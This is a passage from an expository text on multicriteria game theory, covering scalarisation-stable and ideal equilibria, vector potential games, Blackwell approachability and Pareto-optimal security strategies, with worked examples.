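The level version is the strictest and narrows the set the most, but it has to rank actions that the player herself cannot compare. For example, it treats an action with payoff $(3,2)$ as a far worse mistake than one with payoff $(0,3)$, although the two payoffs are incomparable.

### Equilibria that survive a change of weights

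De Marco and Morgan (2007), in *A refinement concept for equilibria in multicriteria games via stable scalarizations*, consider a different kind of stability, under small changes in the weights. They call an equilibrium scalarisation-stable if it is an equilibrium of a trade-off game for some weights, and every trade-off game with nearly the same weights has an equilibrium close to it. They prove that such equilibria exist.

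In the game where player one gets $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, only T against L and B against R pass this test. The equilibria between them fail because they require a weight of exactly 1/2. In the second example, a line segment of equilibria and three single points pass. On that segment player one takes her third action, which gives player two 0 whatever player two does, so this range of equilibria does not come from the choice of weights.

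The refinement rules out much less in the musicians' game. If both musicians randomise and each comes in the morning more than half the time, a small change in one's weights requires only a small change in the other's probability of coming in the morning to restore the equilibrium, so all of these profiles are stable. The refinement rules out only the profiles in which one musician always comes in the morning and the other randomises, because they require the second musician to weight freshness and quiet exactly equally.

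### Rules for choosing among the criteria

Some authors add a rule that settles the conflict between each player's criteria. John Roemer models a player as an organisation whose factions, one per criterion, bargain with each other. They reach the weighted Nash bargaining solution, which maximises a product of their gains over the disagreement point (what they get if talks fail), with more weight on the gains of stronger factions. This does not narrow the set, because every Pareto equilibrium is the outcome for some bargaining weights.

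*Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution Equilibria* (De Marco and Morgan, 2009) applies another bargaining solution to players with two criteria. The solution moves each criterion the same fraction of the way from its value at the disagreement point to the highest value the player could reach if she cared about that criterion alone, and makes this fraction as large as possible. An equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, the disagreement point varies continuously with the opponents' strategies and the player can always improve on it in both criteria.

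Take $(0,0)$, the payoff from a crowded evening, as the musicians' disagreement point. If the other musician comes in the morning with probability $q\ge 1/2$, the highest values are 1 for freshness and $q$ for quiet, and equal fractions require $p=q/(3q-1)$. Rearranged, this is

$$\frac1p+\frac1q=3.$$

The other musician's condition gives the same equation, so the square of equilibria shrinks to a curve from $(1/2,1)$ to $(1,1/2)$ that passes through $(2/3,2/3)$. Infinitely many equilibria remain even after the conflict between each player's own payoffs is settled, and a different disagreement point would give different ones.

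Quant and colleagues also study protective strategies, which guard against the worst case. For each action of the opponent, a player sorts her own payoffs from lowest to highest. She then chooses the strategy whose worst sorted list is best, comparing lists from the lowest entry up. Every game has such strategies. In one game where every profile is an equilibrium, each player's protective strategy is a coin toss. In another, the protective strategies form a profile that isn't an equilibrium, because one player could improve both her criteria by deviating. The sorting also assumes that the criteria share a common scale. A player who compares lowest entries prefers $(2,3)$ to $(1,10)$, but if she measures the first criterion in units a tenth of the size, the vectors become $(20,3)$ and $(10,10)$ and she prefers the second. Choosing units for ships and men therefore raises the same problem as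 choosing an exchange rate between them.

Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso, in *Multi-Objective Potential Games via Hypervolume Maximization*, select an equilibrium of a game with a potential by maximising a hypervolume, which measures how much of the payoff space above a reference point a vector dominates. Gerasimou (2018), in *Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences*, has players repeatedly discard dominated actions, including those that become dominated along the way. In games that this process solves, the result is an equilibrium. The process needs no weights or reference point, but it can't start in the rehearsal-room game, where neither action dominates the other.

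### Moves in sequence

In games with several moves, it is natural to require subgame perfection, meaning that the players' plans must form an equilibrium from every later position, including positions they never reach. When players see all earlier moves, working backwards with fixed positive weights on the payoffs finds such plans, but *On Pareto equilibria in vector-valued extensive form games* identifies two ways working backwards without weights can go wrong.

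The first can arise with a single player. Suppose she can stop and take $(1,1)$, or continue and then choose between $(0,3)$ and $(2,2)$. Neither of the last two dominates the other, so an analyst working backwards may settle on $(0,3)$. Since $(0,3)$ does not dominate $(1,1)$, the analyst may then let her stop. But she would do better on both criteria by continuing and choosing $(2,2)$.

The second error involves chance. Suppose a coin decides whether a player chooses between $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ or between $(1,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Taking $(0,1)$ in the first case and $(1,0)$ in the second is undominated each time, but she expects only $(1/2,1/2)$. The other two choices would give her an expected $(2,2)$. Both errors come from using different priorities at different points, and fixed weights prevent this. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding all the subgame-perfect Pareto equilibria.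 The requirement doesn't help a player choose between $(4,0)$ and $(0,1)$ when that is her only move.

### Why one set of axioms is not enough

Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs characterised Nash equilibrium by three conditions, and *Axiomatizations of Pareto Equilibria in Multicriteria Games* extends their result to vector payoffs. First, in a one-player game, the acceptable strategies must be exactly the undominated ones. Second, a profile that is acceptable for the whole game must remain acceptable for any smaller group of players once the others commit to their strategies. Third, a profile that is acceptable for every such smaller group must be acceptable for the whole game.

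Pareto equilibrium is the only rule that meets these conditions. Letting all players but one drop out shows that each player's strategy must be undominated against the others', so the rule accepts only Pareto equilibria. Starting with single players and applying the last condition to pairs, then to groups of three, and so on, shows that it accepts all of them.

Norde and colleagues' characterisation is the one that needs an additional axiom here. It replaces the last condition with the weaker demand that the rule always yield an answer, and the rule need not accept every strategy that maximises a lone player's payoff. Matching pennies helps show why this can be enough. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to toss their coins, so the rule must accept it. If one player is removed and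 their strategy is fixed at a coin toss, the other faces two actions with an expected payoff of 0 each, and consistency requires the rule to accept a coin toss there too. The rule therefore can't require indifferent players always to show heads.

With vector payoffs this kind of argument rarely works. Suppose a lone player chooses between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and we want to force the rule to accept a coin toss. We would need a larger game that has only one Pareto equilibrium and that leaves her with this choice when the others drop out. But any positive weights on the criteria lead to a Pareto equilibrium of the larger game, so its only equilibrium would have to be a Nash equilibrium for all of them. The coin toss would then have to be a best reply whatever her weights, but with more weight on the first criterion she strictly prefers $(1,0)$. So a rule can leave out the coin toss without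 breaking any of the conditions, and only an additional axiom can force the rule to include it. A larger game could force in this way only the profiles that are equilibria for every choice of weights, which are the ideal equilibria.

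## Ideal equilibrium

Weights lead to Pareto equilibria easily enough, but an analyst usually doesn't know which weights the players have. Voorneveld, Grahn and Dufwenberg (2000), in *Ideal equilibria in noncooperative multicriteria games*, proposed looking for profiles that are stable whatever the weights are. A mixed profile $x$ is an **ideal equilibrium** if, for every player $i$, every criterion $k$ and every mixed strategy $y_i$,

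$$u_{ik}(y_i,x_{-i})\le u_{ik}(x).$$

In an ideal equilibrium, each player's strategy is an ideal reply, meaning a best reply on every criterion at once. No alternative is better on some criteria and worse on others, whereas a player in a Pareto equilibrium may have such alternatives.

To test for an ideal equilibrium, we only need to check pure deviations. A mixture's payoff on each criterion is a weighted average of the payoffs from its actions, so it can't exceed the best of them. Checking pure deviations isn't enough for Pareto equilibrium, because a 50–50 mixture of two actions can dominate an action that no pure action dominates.

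A player with an ideal reply faces no conflict between her criteria. Let $v$ be the vector her ideal reply gives. Any other vector she can attain is lower than $v$ on at least one criterion and higher on none, so $v$ Pareto dominates it. Her undominated replies therefore all give $v$, which makes them all ideal. Any mixture of ideal replies also gives $v$, so the set of ideal replies is convex, as Nash's proof requires. The proof still fails, because a player may have no ideal reply.

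### A few trade-off games are enough

Voorneveld and colleagues proved that ideal equilibria are the strategy profiles that are Nash equilibria for all weights on the payoffs, and that an analyst can find them by comparing a few trade-off games.

**Theorem.** In a finite game where no player has more than $T$ criteria, the following are equivalent:

- $x$ is an ideal equilibrium;
- $x$ is a Nash equilibrium of every trade-off game;
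- $x$ is a Nash equilibrium of $T$ particular trade-off games. In game $t$, each player puts all her weight on criterion $t$, or on her last criterion if she has fewer than $t$.

Suppose $x$ is ideal, and let $d$ be the change in a player's payoff vector when she deviates. No entry of $d$ is positive, so $w\cdot d\le 0$ for any non-negative weights $w$. Hence $x$ is a Nash equilibrium of every trade-off game, including the $T$ games. Conversely, suppose $x$ is a Nash equilibrium of all $T$ games. For each criterion $k$ of player $i$, she maximises that criterion alone in one of these games, so no deviation of hers can raise it. This holds for all players and all their criteria, so $x$ is ideal.

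With ten players and three criteria each, there are 59,049 ways to choose one criterion for each player, but three games suffice. A player's incentive to deviate depends only on her own weights, so one game can test one criterion for each of the ten players at once. The bound $T$ is exact. With two criteria per player, for example, one trade-off game can't be enough, because it always has a Nash equilibrium, while some vector games have no ideal equilibrium.

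The rehearsal-room game has no ideal equilibrium. If both musicians care only about freshness, each comes in the morning whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (A,A). If both care only about quiet, each wants to avoid the other, and the equilibria are (A,B), (B,A) and the profile in which both toss a fair coin. These two games have no equilibrium in common.

Now suppose building work makes the evenings noisy, so that a musician who comes alone in the evening gets (0,0) instead of (0,1). The freshness game is unchanged. In the quiet game, a musician whose rival always comes in the morning gets 0 either way, so (A,A) is now an equilibrium there too. It is the only ideal equilibrium, and each musician gets (1,0).

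The comparison requires every equilibrium of at least one of the $T$ games, because a solver that returns a single equilibrium per game could return two different ones and miss a profile that both games share. A better method is to list all the equilibria of the game that has the fewest and test each on the remaining criteria. This can still be slow, because with one criterion per player an ideal equilibrium is just a Nash equilibrium. For two players, each game's equilibria form a finite union of polytopes. The ideal equilibria are the intersection of these unions, so they also form a finite union of polytopes and cannot form the curved sets that occur with weak Pareto equilibria.

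### How far the robustness reaches

At an ideal equilibrium, the players don't need to know each other's weights, or even their own. A player who cares only about the first criterion on some days and only about the second on others never has a reason to change her strategy. Players don't need to have weights at all, because an ideal reply maximizes any function of a player's average payoffs that never falls when one of them rises.

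The guarantee is weaker for a player who cares about a single play. She may turn down an ideal reply for a small chance of a very high payoff, as in the game where the rival randomises among L, M and R. This can't happen if the ideal equilibrium is in pure strategies, because the player then gets one payoff vector for certain and no deviation can lead to an outcome that is better on any criterion.

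Most ideal equilibria are of this safe kind, because a player randomises in an ideal equilibrium only if she is indifferent on every criterion separately. Suppose two players with $K_1$ and $K_2$ criteria mix $m_1$ and $m_2$ actions. Player one's indifference imposes $K_1(m_1-1)$ equations on player two's $m_2-1$ free probabilities, and player two's imposes $K_2(m_2-1)$ equations on player one's $m_1-1$. Unless the payoffs happen to line up, there can't be more equations than unknowns, so

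$$K_1(m_1-1)\le m_2-1\quad\text{and}\quad K_2(m_2-1)\le m_1-1.$$

If either player has more than one criterion, these conditions hold simultaneously only when $m_1=m_2=1$. Extra criteria therefore enlarge the set of Pareto equilibria and reduce the set of ideal equilibria to a few pure profiles, if any.

### What a partial opinion adds

Players who know something about their priorities, but not an exact trade-off rate, can have more ideal equilibria. As before, let $C$ be the set of changes that a player regards as no loss. A strategy is ideal for her if moving to it from any alternative is a change in $C$. Deepan and colleagues prove that, when $C$ is a closed convex cone, we can again compare a family of trade-off games. We choose the weights so that a change belongs to $C$ exactly when each weighting gives it a non-negative value.

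If the musicians are sure that a unit of freshness is worth at least a unit of quiet, two weightings describe $C$, one that counts only freshness and one that counts both criteria equally. With equal weights, the equilibria are all the profiles in which at least one musician always comes in the morning. The other rows of this table follow in the same way, for the original game without building work.

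| What both musicians are sure of | Weights on (freshness, quiet) to compare | Ideal equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1,0) and (0,1) | none |
| freshness is worth at least as much as quiet | (1,0) and (1,1) | (A,A) |
| quiet is worth at least as much as freshness | (0,1) and (1,1) | (A,B) and (B,A) |
| quiet is worth exactly twice as much as freshness | (1,2) | (A,B), (B,A) and the profile with $p=q=3/4$ |

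So the musicians need only agree on which payoff matters more, not by how much, for the game to have an ideal equilibrium. A firmer opinion makes $C$ larger, which may add ideal equilibria but never removes any, and may remove weak Pareto equilibria but never adds any. If the opinion fixes an exact exchange rate between the payoffs, both sets coincide with the Nash equilibria of one trade-off game.

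Some natural preferences don't fit a convex cone. Consider a committee of three, with one criterion for each member, that accepts a change if at least two members don't lose by it. It accepts $(1,1,-3)$ and $(-3,1,1)$ but rejects their sum, $(-2,2,-2)$, so no family of weights describes its preferences. The definition of ideal equilibrium still applies, and requires a strategy that wins or ties a majority vote against every alternative.

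### A stable profile can be bad for everyone

Two herders share a pasture and each keeps a large herd (A) or a small one (B). Their payoffs are milk and meat. Each gets (1,1) if both herds are large and (2,2) if both are small. If the herds differ, the owner of the large herd gets (3,3) and the other gets (0,0).

A large herd brings more milk and more meat whatever the neighbour does, so (A,A) is the only ideal equilibrium. At an ideal equilibrium, no player faces a trade-off among their own payoffs, but the players' interests can still conflict. Here, both herders would get twice as much from (B,B). With weights that sum to 1, every trade-off game is the same prisoner's dilemma, so learning the herders' weights would not help an analyst or the herders.

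### When an ideal equilibrium exists

A player who chooses a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and gets $(t,1-t)$ has no ideal reply, so a game that contains such a player has no ideal equilibrium. Her strategy set is compact and convex and her payoffs are linear, so the usual assumptions for the existence of a Nash equilibrium do not guarantee an ideal equilibrium. An existence theorem also has to assume something about how the criteria are related.

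One such assumption is that, for any two of a player's strategies, she has a third that does at least as well as both on every criterion. If her strategy set is compact and her payoffs are continuous, she has a best strategy for each criterion taken alone. By the assumption, some strategy does at least as well as the first two of these on every criterion, another does at least as well as that strategy and the third, and so on. The last strategy is best on every criterion, so it is ideal. If the strategy sets are also convex and, on each criterion, any strategy between two others does at least as well as the worse of them, the ideal replies form a convex set, and Kakutani's theorem gives an ideal equilibrium.

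This assumption requires an ideal reply to everything the other players might do, which is more than an equilibrium needs. Radjef and Fahem (2009), in *A note on ideal Nash equilibrium in multicriteria games*, instead combine the finite family of trade-off games from the theorem above with a result on maximal elements, which gives conditions under which a collection of "better than" relations leaves some point that nothing beats. Yang, Meng and Wang (2017), in *On the existence of ideal Nash equilibria in discontinuous games with infinite criteria*, treat games in which payoffs can be discontinuous and there are infinitely many criteria, as when a player has a separate payoff for every future year.

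### Games with a vector potential

Voorneveld (1999), in *Potential games and interactive decisions with multiple criteria*, describes potential games as games in which a single function contains all the information about the players' goals needed to find the equilibria. The vector potentials $P$ that Patrone and colleagues use are exact, so when one player alone changes her action, her payoff vector and $P$ change by the same amount. Levaggi and Pusillo (2017), in *Classes of multiojectives games possessing Pareto equilibria*, study two looser kinds. With a weighted potential, when one player alone changes her action, each entry of her payoff vector changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in the same entry of $P$, and the multiple can differ between players and criteria. With an ordinal potential, each entry of her payoff vector rises exactly when the same entry of $P$ rises.

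A finite game with either of these still has a Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies. Ideal equilibrium is a stronger requirement than Pareto equilibrium: a pure profile is ideal exactly when no player acting alone can raise any entry of $P$. A pure profile that maximises every entry of $P$ at once is therefore ideal. The rehearsal-room game has a potential but no such profile, since the first entry is highest at (A,A) and the second when the musicians come at different times.

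Voorneveld and colleagues used potentials to identify a class of games that have ideal equilibria, and one of their examples starts from an ordinal potential game and gives each player two criteria. To see how this can work, suppose a finite game has one payoff per player and an ordinal potential, and the potential is added as every player's second criterion. At an outcome where the potential is highest, no player can raise either her own payoff or the potential by moving alone, so the outcome is an ideal equilibrium.

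Levaggi and Pusillo give this game, which has a weighted potential:

| | Column player: L | Column player: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: T** | (4,3) ; (4,2) | (1,0) ; (6,0) |
| **Row player: B** | (8,0) ; (1,0) | (3,3) ; (2,2) |

The potential is (0,1) at T against L, (3,1) at B against R and (2,0) in the other two cells. Both T against L and B against R are Pareto equilibria. Only B against R is ideal, since each player would lose on both criteria by moving. At T against L, each player could gain on the first criterion by moving. The row player's payoffs would go from (4,3) to (8,0) and the column player's from (4,2) to (6,0).

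Yet each player does better on the first criterion at T against L than at B against R, and no worse on any other. Two players who knew that neither cared too much about the first criterion could sensibly settle on T against L. The row player has no reason to deviate if her weight on that criterion is at most 3/7, and the column player has none if his is at most 1/2. At an ideal equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, whatever the weights, but the players won't necessarily choose it.

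Patrone and colleagues prove that a two-player game with exactly opposed vector payoffs has an exact potential if and only if player one's payoff is $f(a_1)-g(a_2)$ for some vector functions $f$ and $g$. Each player's best action then doesn't depend on the other's, so an ideal equilibrium exists when player one has an action that maximizes every entry of $f$ and player two has one that maximizes every entry of $g$.

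In practice the criteria often pull apart even when a potential exists. In Levaggi and Pusillo's water model, firm $i$ takes $x_i$ from a shared international body of water and $y_i$ from its own local source. Its first payoff is the local benefit less the cost of treating the water,

$$b_i y_i-c\,(x_1+x_2+y_1+y_2),$$

and its second is its market profit, which depends on its own total $x_i+y_i$ and on the price. The game has an ordinal potential. To be best on the first payoff, a firm must take nothing from the shared water, and as much as it can from its own source if $b_i$ is above $c$, or nothing if $b_i$ is below $c$. Profit instead calls for a particular total that depends on the rival's output. The two fit together in special cases, such as $b_i=c$, where the first payoff only requires the firm to leave the shared water alone and it can take its most profitable total from its own source.

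### The same axioms with a stricter lone player

Voorneveld and colleagues also give axioms for ideal equilibrium, based on consistency. Of the three conditions that characterise Pareto equilibrium, two link a game to its smaller groups of players, and the third requires the rule to accept the undominated strategies in a one-player game. The axioms for ideal equilibrium keep the first two conditions and change the third, so that the rule accepts the strategies that are best on every criterion.

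The same argument as for Pareto equilibrium then shows that the rule accepts exactly the ideal equilibria. The two concepts therefore differ only in how they treat a lone player whose criteria conflict. If her options give $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the Pareto rule accepts every strategy and the ideal rule accepts none. This is also why no characterisation of ideal equilibrium can require a rule to always yield an answer, although that requirement works well for ordinary games.

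### Small changes to the game

An analyst who finds an ideal equilibrium in a model will want to know whether it remains ideal if the payoffs contain an error. Deepan and colleagues count two games as close if, for every player, the payoffs are close at every profile and the available strategies, which may depend on what the others do, are nearly the same. They prove that if a sequence of games converges, and ideal equilibria of these games converge to some profile, that profile is an ideal equilibrium of the limit game. This holds because the definition of ideal equilibrium consists of weak inequalities, which are preserved in the limit. The argument works for any closed cone $C$, so it also covers the committee that votes by majority.

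If a game with compact strategy sets has no ideal equilibrium, neither does any game close enough to it. Otherwise there would be games with ideal equilibria arbitrarily close to it, and a sequence of these equilibria would converge to an ideal equilibrium of the original game. So if an analyst finds that the rehearsal-room game has none, slightly better measurements shouldn't change that conclusion.

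Small changes in payoffs can destroy an ideal equilibrium more easily than they can create one. In the game with building work, (A,A) is ideal because the evening is exactly as noisy as a shared morning. If a lone evening booking were even 0.01 units quieter, a musician who cares only about quiet would switch, and no ideal equilibrium would remain. The herders' equilibrium is more robust because each herder's action is strictly better on both criteria, so it stays ideal as long as every payoff changes by less than 1/2.

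Deepan and colleagues also prove that, for most games with an ideal equilibrium, a small change to the game moves the whole set of ideal equilibria only a little. "Most" here means a dense set that contains a countable intersection of dense open sets. The result covers only changes that leave the game with an ideal equilibrium, so it does not apply to the musicians whose equilibrium disappears.

At the remaining games, the set can shrink abruptly. In one example, which we can read as a city paying a contractor, the city offers $z$ per unit of work, and the contractor chooses an amount of work $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns $zx$. The city wants $z-x$ to be as low as possible. The contractor chooses $x=1$ for every positive $z$ but is indifferent at $z=0$. If the city expects him to do no work when he is indifferent, it gets $z-1$ from a positive offer and 0 from offering nothing. It can then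 come as close to $-1$ as it likes, but no offer is best. If it expects him to break ties in its favour, its best offer is $z=0$.

### Payoffs known only as intervals

The same theory applies when a player has a single payoff that is known only to lie in an interval. Suppose one interval is at least as good as another if its lower and upper ends are each at least as high as the other's. The two ends then serve as two criteria, so the game is a multicriteria game. By the theorem, a profile is an ideal equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of both the ordinary game with the lowest payoffs and the one with the highest.

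Suppose two cafés each decide whether to open on Sunday. A café that opens alone earns between 2 and 4, each café loses between 0.5 and 1.5 if both open, and a closed café earns nothing. In both the ordinary game with the lowest payoffs and the one with the highest, it is an equilibrium for one café to open and the other to stay closed. Each game also has a mixed equilibrium, where each café opens with probability 4/7 in the first game and 8/9 in the second. Because these mixed equilibria differ, only the two pure equilibria are ideal.

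These intervals don't include 0, the payoff of a closed café, so the two equilibria hold whatever the true payoffs are. When intervals overlap, an equilibrium may not hold for the true payoffs. An action worth between 1 and 5 counts as better than one worth between 0 and 4, but the first might actually be worth 1 and the second 4.

### How often the set is empty

The main objection to ideal equilibrium is that it rarely exists. We can put a number on this for games with no structure at all. Let two players have $m$ actions and $K$ criteria each, and draw every payoff independently from a continuous distribution. A given pair of actions is an ideal equilibrium if each action is the best of $m$ on all $K$ criteria, which has probability $m^{-2K}$. There are $m^2$ pairs, so the expected number of pure ideal equilibria is

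$$m^{2-2K}.$$

In a two-player game with independent random payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution and the same number of actions for each player, the expected number of pure ideal equilibria is 1 with one criterion. With two criteria, it is 1/4 when each player has two actions, 1/9 with three and 1/100 with ten, and the probability that the game has a pure ideal equilibrium is no higher. Allowing mixed strategies doesn't make an ideal equilibrium more likely in the two-criteria case, because a mixed one requires an exact coincidence among the payoffs. The odds are better when the criteria tend to agree, but analysts usually use vector payoffs because the criteria conflict.

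This makes ideal equilibrium a poor general theory of how people will play, since in most games it predicts nothing. It is much more useful as a test. Checking a pure profile takes a few comparisons, and if the profile passes, we know it is stable without estimating weights. If Rigby's group had found an ideal equilibrium, they could have answered without an exchange rate between delay and losses.

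If a game has no ideal equilibrium, then every profile has some player who would leave it under some weights. Any prediction therefore depends on weights, and testing a profile shows whose weights matter. In the rehearsal-room game, (A,B) fails the test only because the evening musician might care more about freshness than quiet, so the other musician's priorities don't affect whether (A,B) is an equilibrium.

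The test does not distinguish near misses from complete failures. If a lone evening brings 0.01 units of quiet, (A,A) is no longer ideal, even though a musician would leave it only if she valued quiet more than 100 times as much as freshness. Most analysts would readily predict (A,A). When no profile is ideal, it therefore makes sense to report the range of weights that supports each Pareto equilibrium of interest.

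## Approachable sets, vector saddle points and security strategies

An equilibrium is stable, but a player may care more about the worst that can happen to her. In an ordinary zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two concerns lead to the same strategies. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite game of this kind has a value. The row player has a mixed strategy that earns her at least the value on average, whatever the column player does, and he has one that limits her average payoff to at most the value, whatever she does. The pairs of such strategies are exactly the Nash equilibria. With vector payoffs, the strategies that guarantee something are no longer the same as those that form equilibria, and "guarantee" has more than one sensible meaning.

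The zero-sum game with (1,0) and (0,1) on the diagonal and (0,0) elsewhere is a good test case. Finding all its equilibria required different weights for the two players. The row player wants high entries. If she and the column player choose their first actions with probabilities $p$ and $q$, her expected payoff is $(pq,\,(1-p)(1-q))$. Every profile in which both players randomise is a Pareto equilibrium, so knowing the equilibria barely helps her choose $p$.

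### What a player can force over many rounds

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, let the players repeat the game and asked where the row player can steer her average payoff vector. She can approach a set $S$ if she has a way of playing, which may depend on everything that has happened so far, that makes the distance between her average and $S$ shrink to zero whatever the column player does. For closed convex sets Blackwell's condition is short:

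**She can approach $S$ if and only if, for every mixed strategy $q$ of the column player, she has a mixed strategy $p$ whose expected payoff vector $u(p,q)$ lies in $S$.**

The condition lets her choose $p$ after seeing $q$, although in the repeated game she never knows what he will do next. With one criterion and $S$ the set of numbers that are at least $v$, this is the minimax theorem. If the condition fails for some $q$, the column player can use that $q$ in every round. Her average payoff then converges to her attainable set against $q$, which is disjoint from $S$.

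In the diagonal game, let $S$ contain all pairs of averages $(a,b)$ with

$$\sqrt a+\sqrt b\ \ge\ 1.$$

This set is convex because the left-hand side is concave. If the row player answers $q$ with $p=q$, she expects $(q^2,(1-q)^2)$. The square roots are $q$ and $1-q$, which add up to 1, so she can approach $S$.

To do this, she checks before each round whether her current average lies in $S$. If it doesn't, she finds the nearest point $s$ of $S$, uses the direction from her average to $s$ as weights, and plays an optimal strategy of the resulting zero-sum game. Suppose that after 18 rounds she has received (0,1) seven times and (0,0) eleven times. Her average is $(0,7/18)$ and the nearest point of $S$ is $(1/9,4/9)$, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1. She takes her first action with probability 1/3, which makes twice the first entry plus the second equal to 2/3 on average, whatever he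 does. The same sum at $s$ is also 2/3, so her expected payoff in the next round lies on the line that touches $S$ at $s$, while her current average lies below that line.

We can see why this works by tracking the distance $d_t$ from $S$ after $t$ rounds. Write $m_t$ for her average and $g$ for her next payoff. Since $s$ belongs to $S$,

$$(t+1)^2d_{t+1}^2\ \le\ t^2d_t^2+2t\,(m_t-s)\cdot(g-s)+|g-s|^2.$$

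Her choice of strategy makes the middle term at most zero in expectation, and the last term is at most 2 here. The expected squared distance after $T$ rounds is therefore at most $2/T$, or a distance of about 0.014 after 10,000 rounds. *Que-sais je?* (2017), a blog post on the theorem, presents a variant from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi that reaches the $1/\sqrt T$ rate with high probability, which Blackwell's strategy does not.

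She can't force her average past the curve. Since $\sqrt{pq}$ is at most $(p+q)/2$ and $\sqrt{(1-p)(1-q)}$ is at most $(2-p-q)/2$, the two roots add up to at most 1, with equality only if $p=q$. A column player who repeats one $q$ therefore keeps her average on a line segment that touches $S$ at a single point.

To approach $S$, she must react to past play. If she tosses a fair coin in every round and he always takes his first action, her average payoff tends to $(1/2,0)$, which is outside $S$. A strategy that approaches $S$ would bring her average close to $(1,0)$ against the same opponent.

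If she approaches $S$, she needn't settle her priorities in advance. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the diagonal game has value $w(1-w)$, and every point of $S$ is worth at least that for every $w$. An equilibrium protects her for only one set of weights. The profile with $p=0.1$ and $q=0.9$ gives her $(0.09,0.09)$, which is the best she can do against that $q$ if the second criterion counts nine times as much as the first. If she later finds that the criteria count equally, she has earned 0.09 per round when she could have secured 0.25.

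So approachability suits someone who plays many rounds, cares about her averages, and either distrusts her opponent or knows nothing about him. The guarantee also applies to the payoffs she actually receives, so she doesn't have to treat a lottery as equivalent to its mean.

*Que-sais je?* gives calibrated forecasting as an application. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days on which she announced a 70 percent chance, and similarly for every other number she uses. We can give her one criterion per number to record the errors she makes when she announces it, and ask her to bring all the average errors close to zero. Blackwell's condition is easy to check, because if she knew the chance of rain she would announce the nearest number on her list.

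### Vector minimax points and the missing value

For a single play, the obvious extension of von Neumann's theorem replaces "largest" and "smallest" with "undominated". Nieuwenhuis, in *Some minimax theorems in vector-valued functions* (1983), and Corley, in *Games with Vector Payoffs* (1985), both made this replacement. Their vector saddle points are the Pareto equilibria of a zero-sum game.

To find the maximin points, for each strategy of the row player, we list the payoff vectors in which the column player can't lower one entry without raising another. We then pool these lists and keep the vectors that no other vector in the pool dominates. To find the minimax points, we exchange the players' roles. With one criterion, both procedures give the value of the game.

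In the diagonal game, the maximin points form the curve $\sqrt a+\sqrt b=1$ without its endpoints, the same curve that bounds Blackwell's set. There are no minimax points, because the pool contains vectors arbitrarily close to $(0,0)$ but not $(0,0)$ itself. Under some definitions, which also admit weakly undominated replies, the pool includes $(0,0)$. It is then the only minimax point and is lower than every maximin point, which can't happen with one criterion. For another game, Corley found a line segment of minimax points and part of a curve of maximin points.

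It is unclear what such points guarantee a player. The vector $(1/4,1/4)$ is a maximin point of the diagonal game, and the players reach it if both toss a coin. But a row player who tosses a coin can't count on getting it, since the column player may choose to give her $(1/2,0)$. Nieuwenhuis himself remarked that minimax and maximin points "do not seem to have an easy game-theoretic interpretation", though he thought saddle points did.

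For a single vector $v$ to be the value of a game, the row player must have a strategy that secures at least $v$ on every criterion, and the column player must have one that holds her to at most $v$ on every criterion. In the diagonal game she can secure only $(0,0)$, because he can hold either criterion to 0 by never taking the matching action. If he takes his first action with probability $q$, she can get $q$ on the first criterion or $1-q$ on the second, so the lowest upper bound he can enforce with that strategy is $(q,1-q)$. Since $q$ and $1-q$ cannot both be 0, no vector meets both conditions.

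Ghose and Prasad, in *Solution Concepts in Two-Person Multicriteria Games* (1989), use the term Pareto saddle point for the case where a floor and a ceiling coincide, and show that this happens only if the two strategies are optimal on every criterion separately. A Pareto saddle point is therefore an ideal equilibrium, and just as rare. In their example the row player wants low entries, and the payoffs are (2,3) and (3,2) in the first row and (4,1) and (2,3) in the second. Each pair adds to 5, so a strategy that makes her indifferent on one criterion also makes her indifferent on the other. The value is $(8/3,7/3)$.

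The loss of a common value also has a practical cost. In an ordinary zero-sum game, if two pairs of strategies are equilibria, each player can take a strategy from either pair and the result is still an equilibrium. Corley showed that this fails for vectors. A game that both Corley and Ghose and Prasad use makes it easy to see. Written as the row player's gains, it is:

| | Column player: first action | Column player: second action |
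|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first action** | (0,0) | (-2,1) |
| **Row player: second action** | (-1,2) | (0,0) |

It is a Pareto equilibrium for the row player to toss a coin and the column player to take his second action. It is also one for her to take her second action and him to toss a coin. If both toss a coin, she expects $(-3/4,3/4)$, but her second action would give her $(-1/2,1)$, which is better on both criteria, so this is not a Pareto equilibrium. A player who wants to do her part in an equilibrium must therefore know which one the other player has in mind.

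### Floors on every criterion

Ghose and Prasad proposed that a player look at the worst case on each criterion separately. The security level of a strategy $p$ is the vector with entries

$$\min_q u_k(p,q),\qquad k=1,\dots,K,$$

and $p$ is a Pareto-optimal security strategy if no other strategy has a security level that Pareto dominates this one. The definition doesn't mention the opponent's aims, so it applies equally well when the opponent is the weather.

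In the game above, the row player's security level on the first criterion is highest if she takes her first action with probability 1/3, and on the second criterion if that probability is 2/3. All the probabilities from 1/3 to 2/3 are security strategies, and the same holds for the column player. If both players use security strategies, the row player can always do better on at least one criterion, and no worse on the other, by switching to her second action. So no Pareto equilibrium of this game consists of two security strategies.

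Acosta-Ortega and Rafels prove that a *weak* Pareto equilibrium in security strategies always exists. For any one criterion, each player has a security strategy that is also optimal in the ordinary zero-sum game on that criterion alone. If both use these strategies, neither can gain on that criterion by deviating alone, so neither can gain on all criteria at once. In the example, one such equilibrium has both players taking their first action with probability 1/3. It is only weak, because the row player could switch to her second action and gain on the first criterion without losing on the second.

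Security strategies are much easier to compute than equilibria. Puerto and Fernández García (1997), in *Vector linear programming in zero-sum multicriteria matrix games*, find them with a linear program that has several objectives. It maximises the floors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ subject to

$$\sum_i p_i\,u_k(i,j)\ \ge\ v_k\quad\text{for every column } j \text{ and criterion } k.$$

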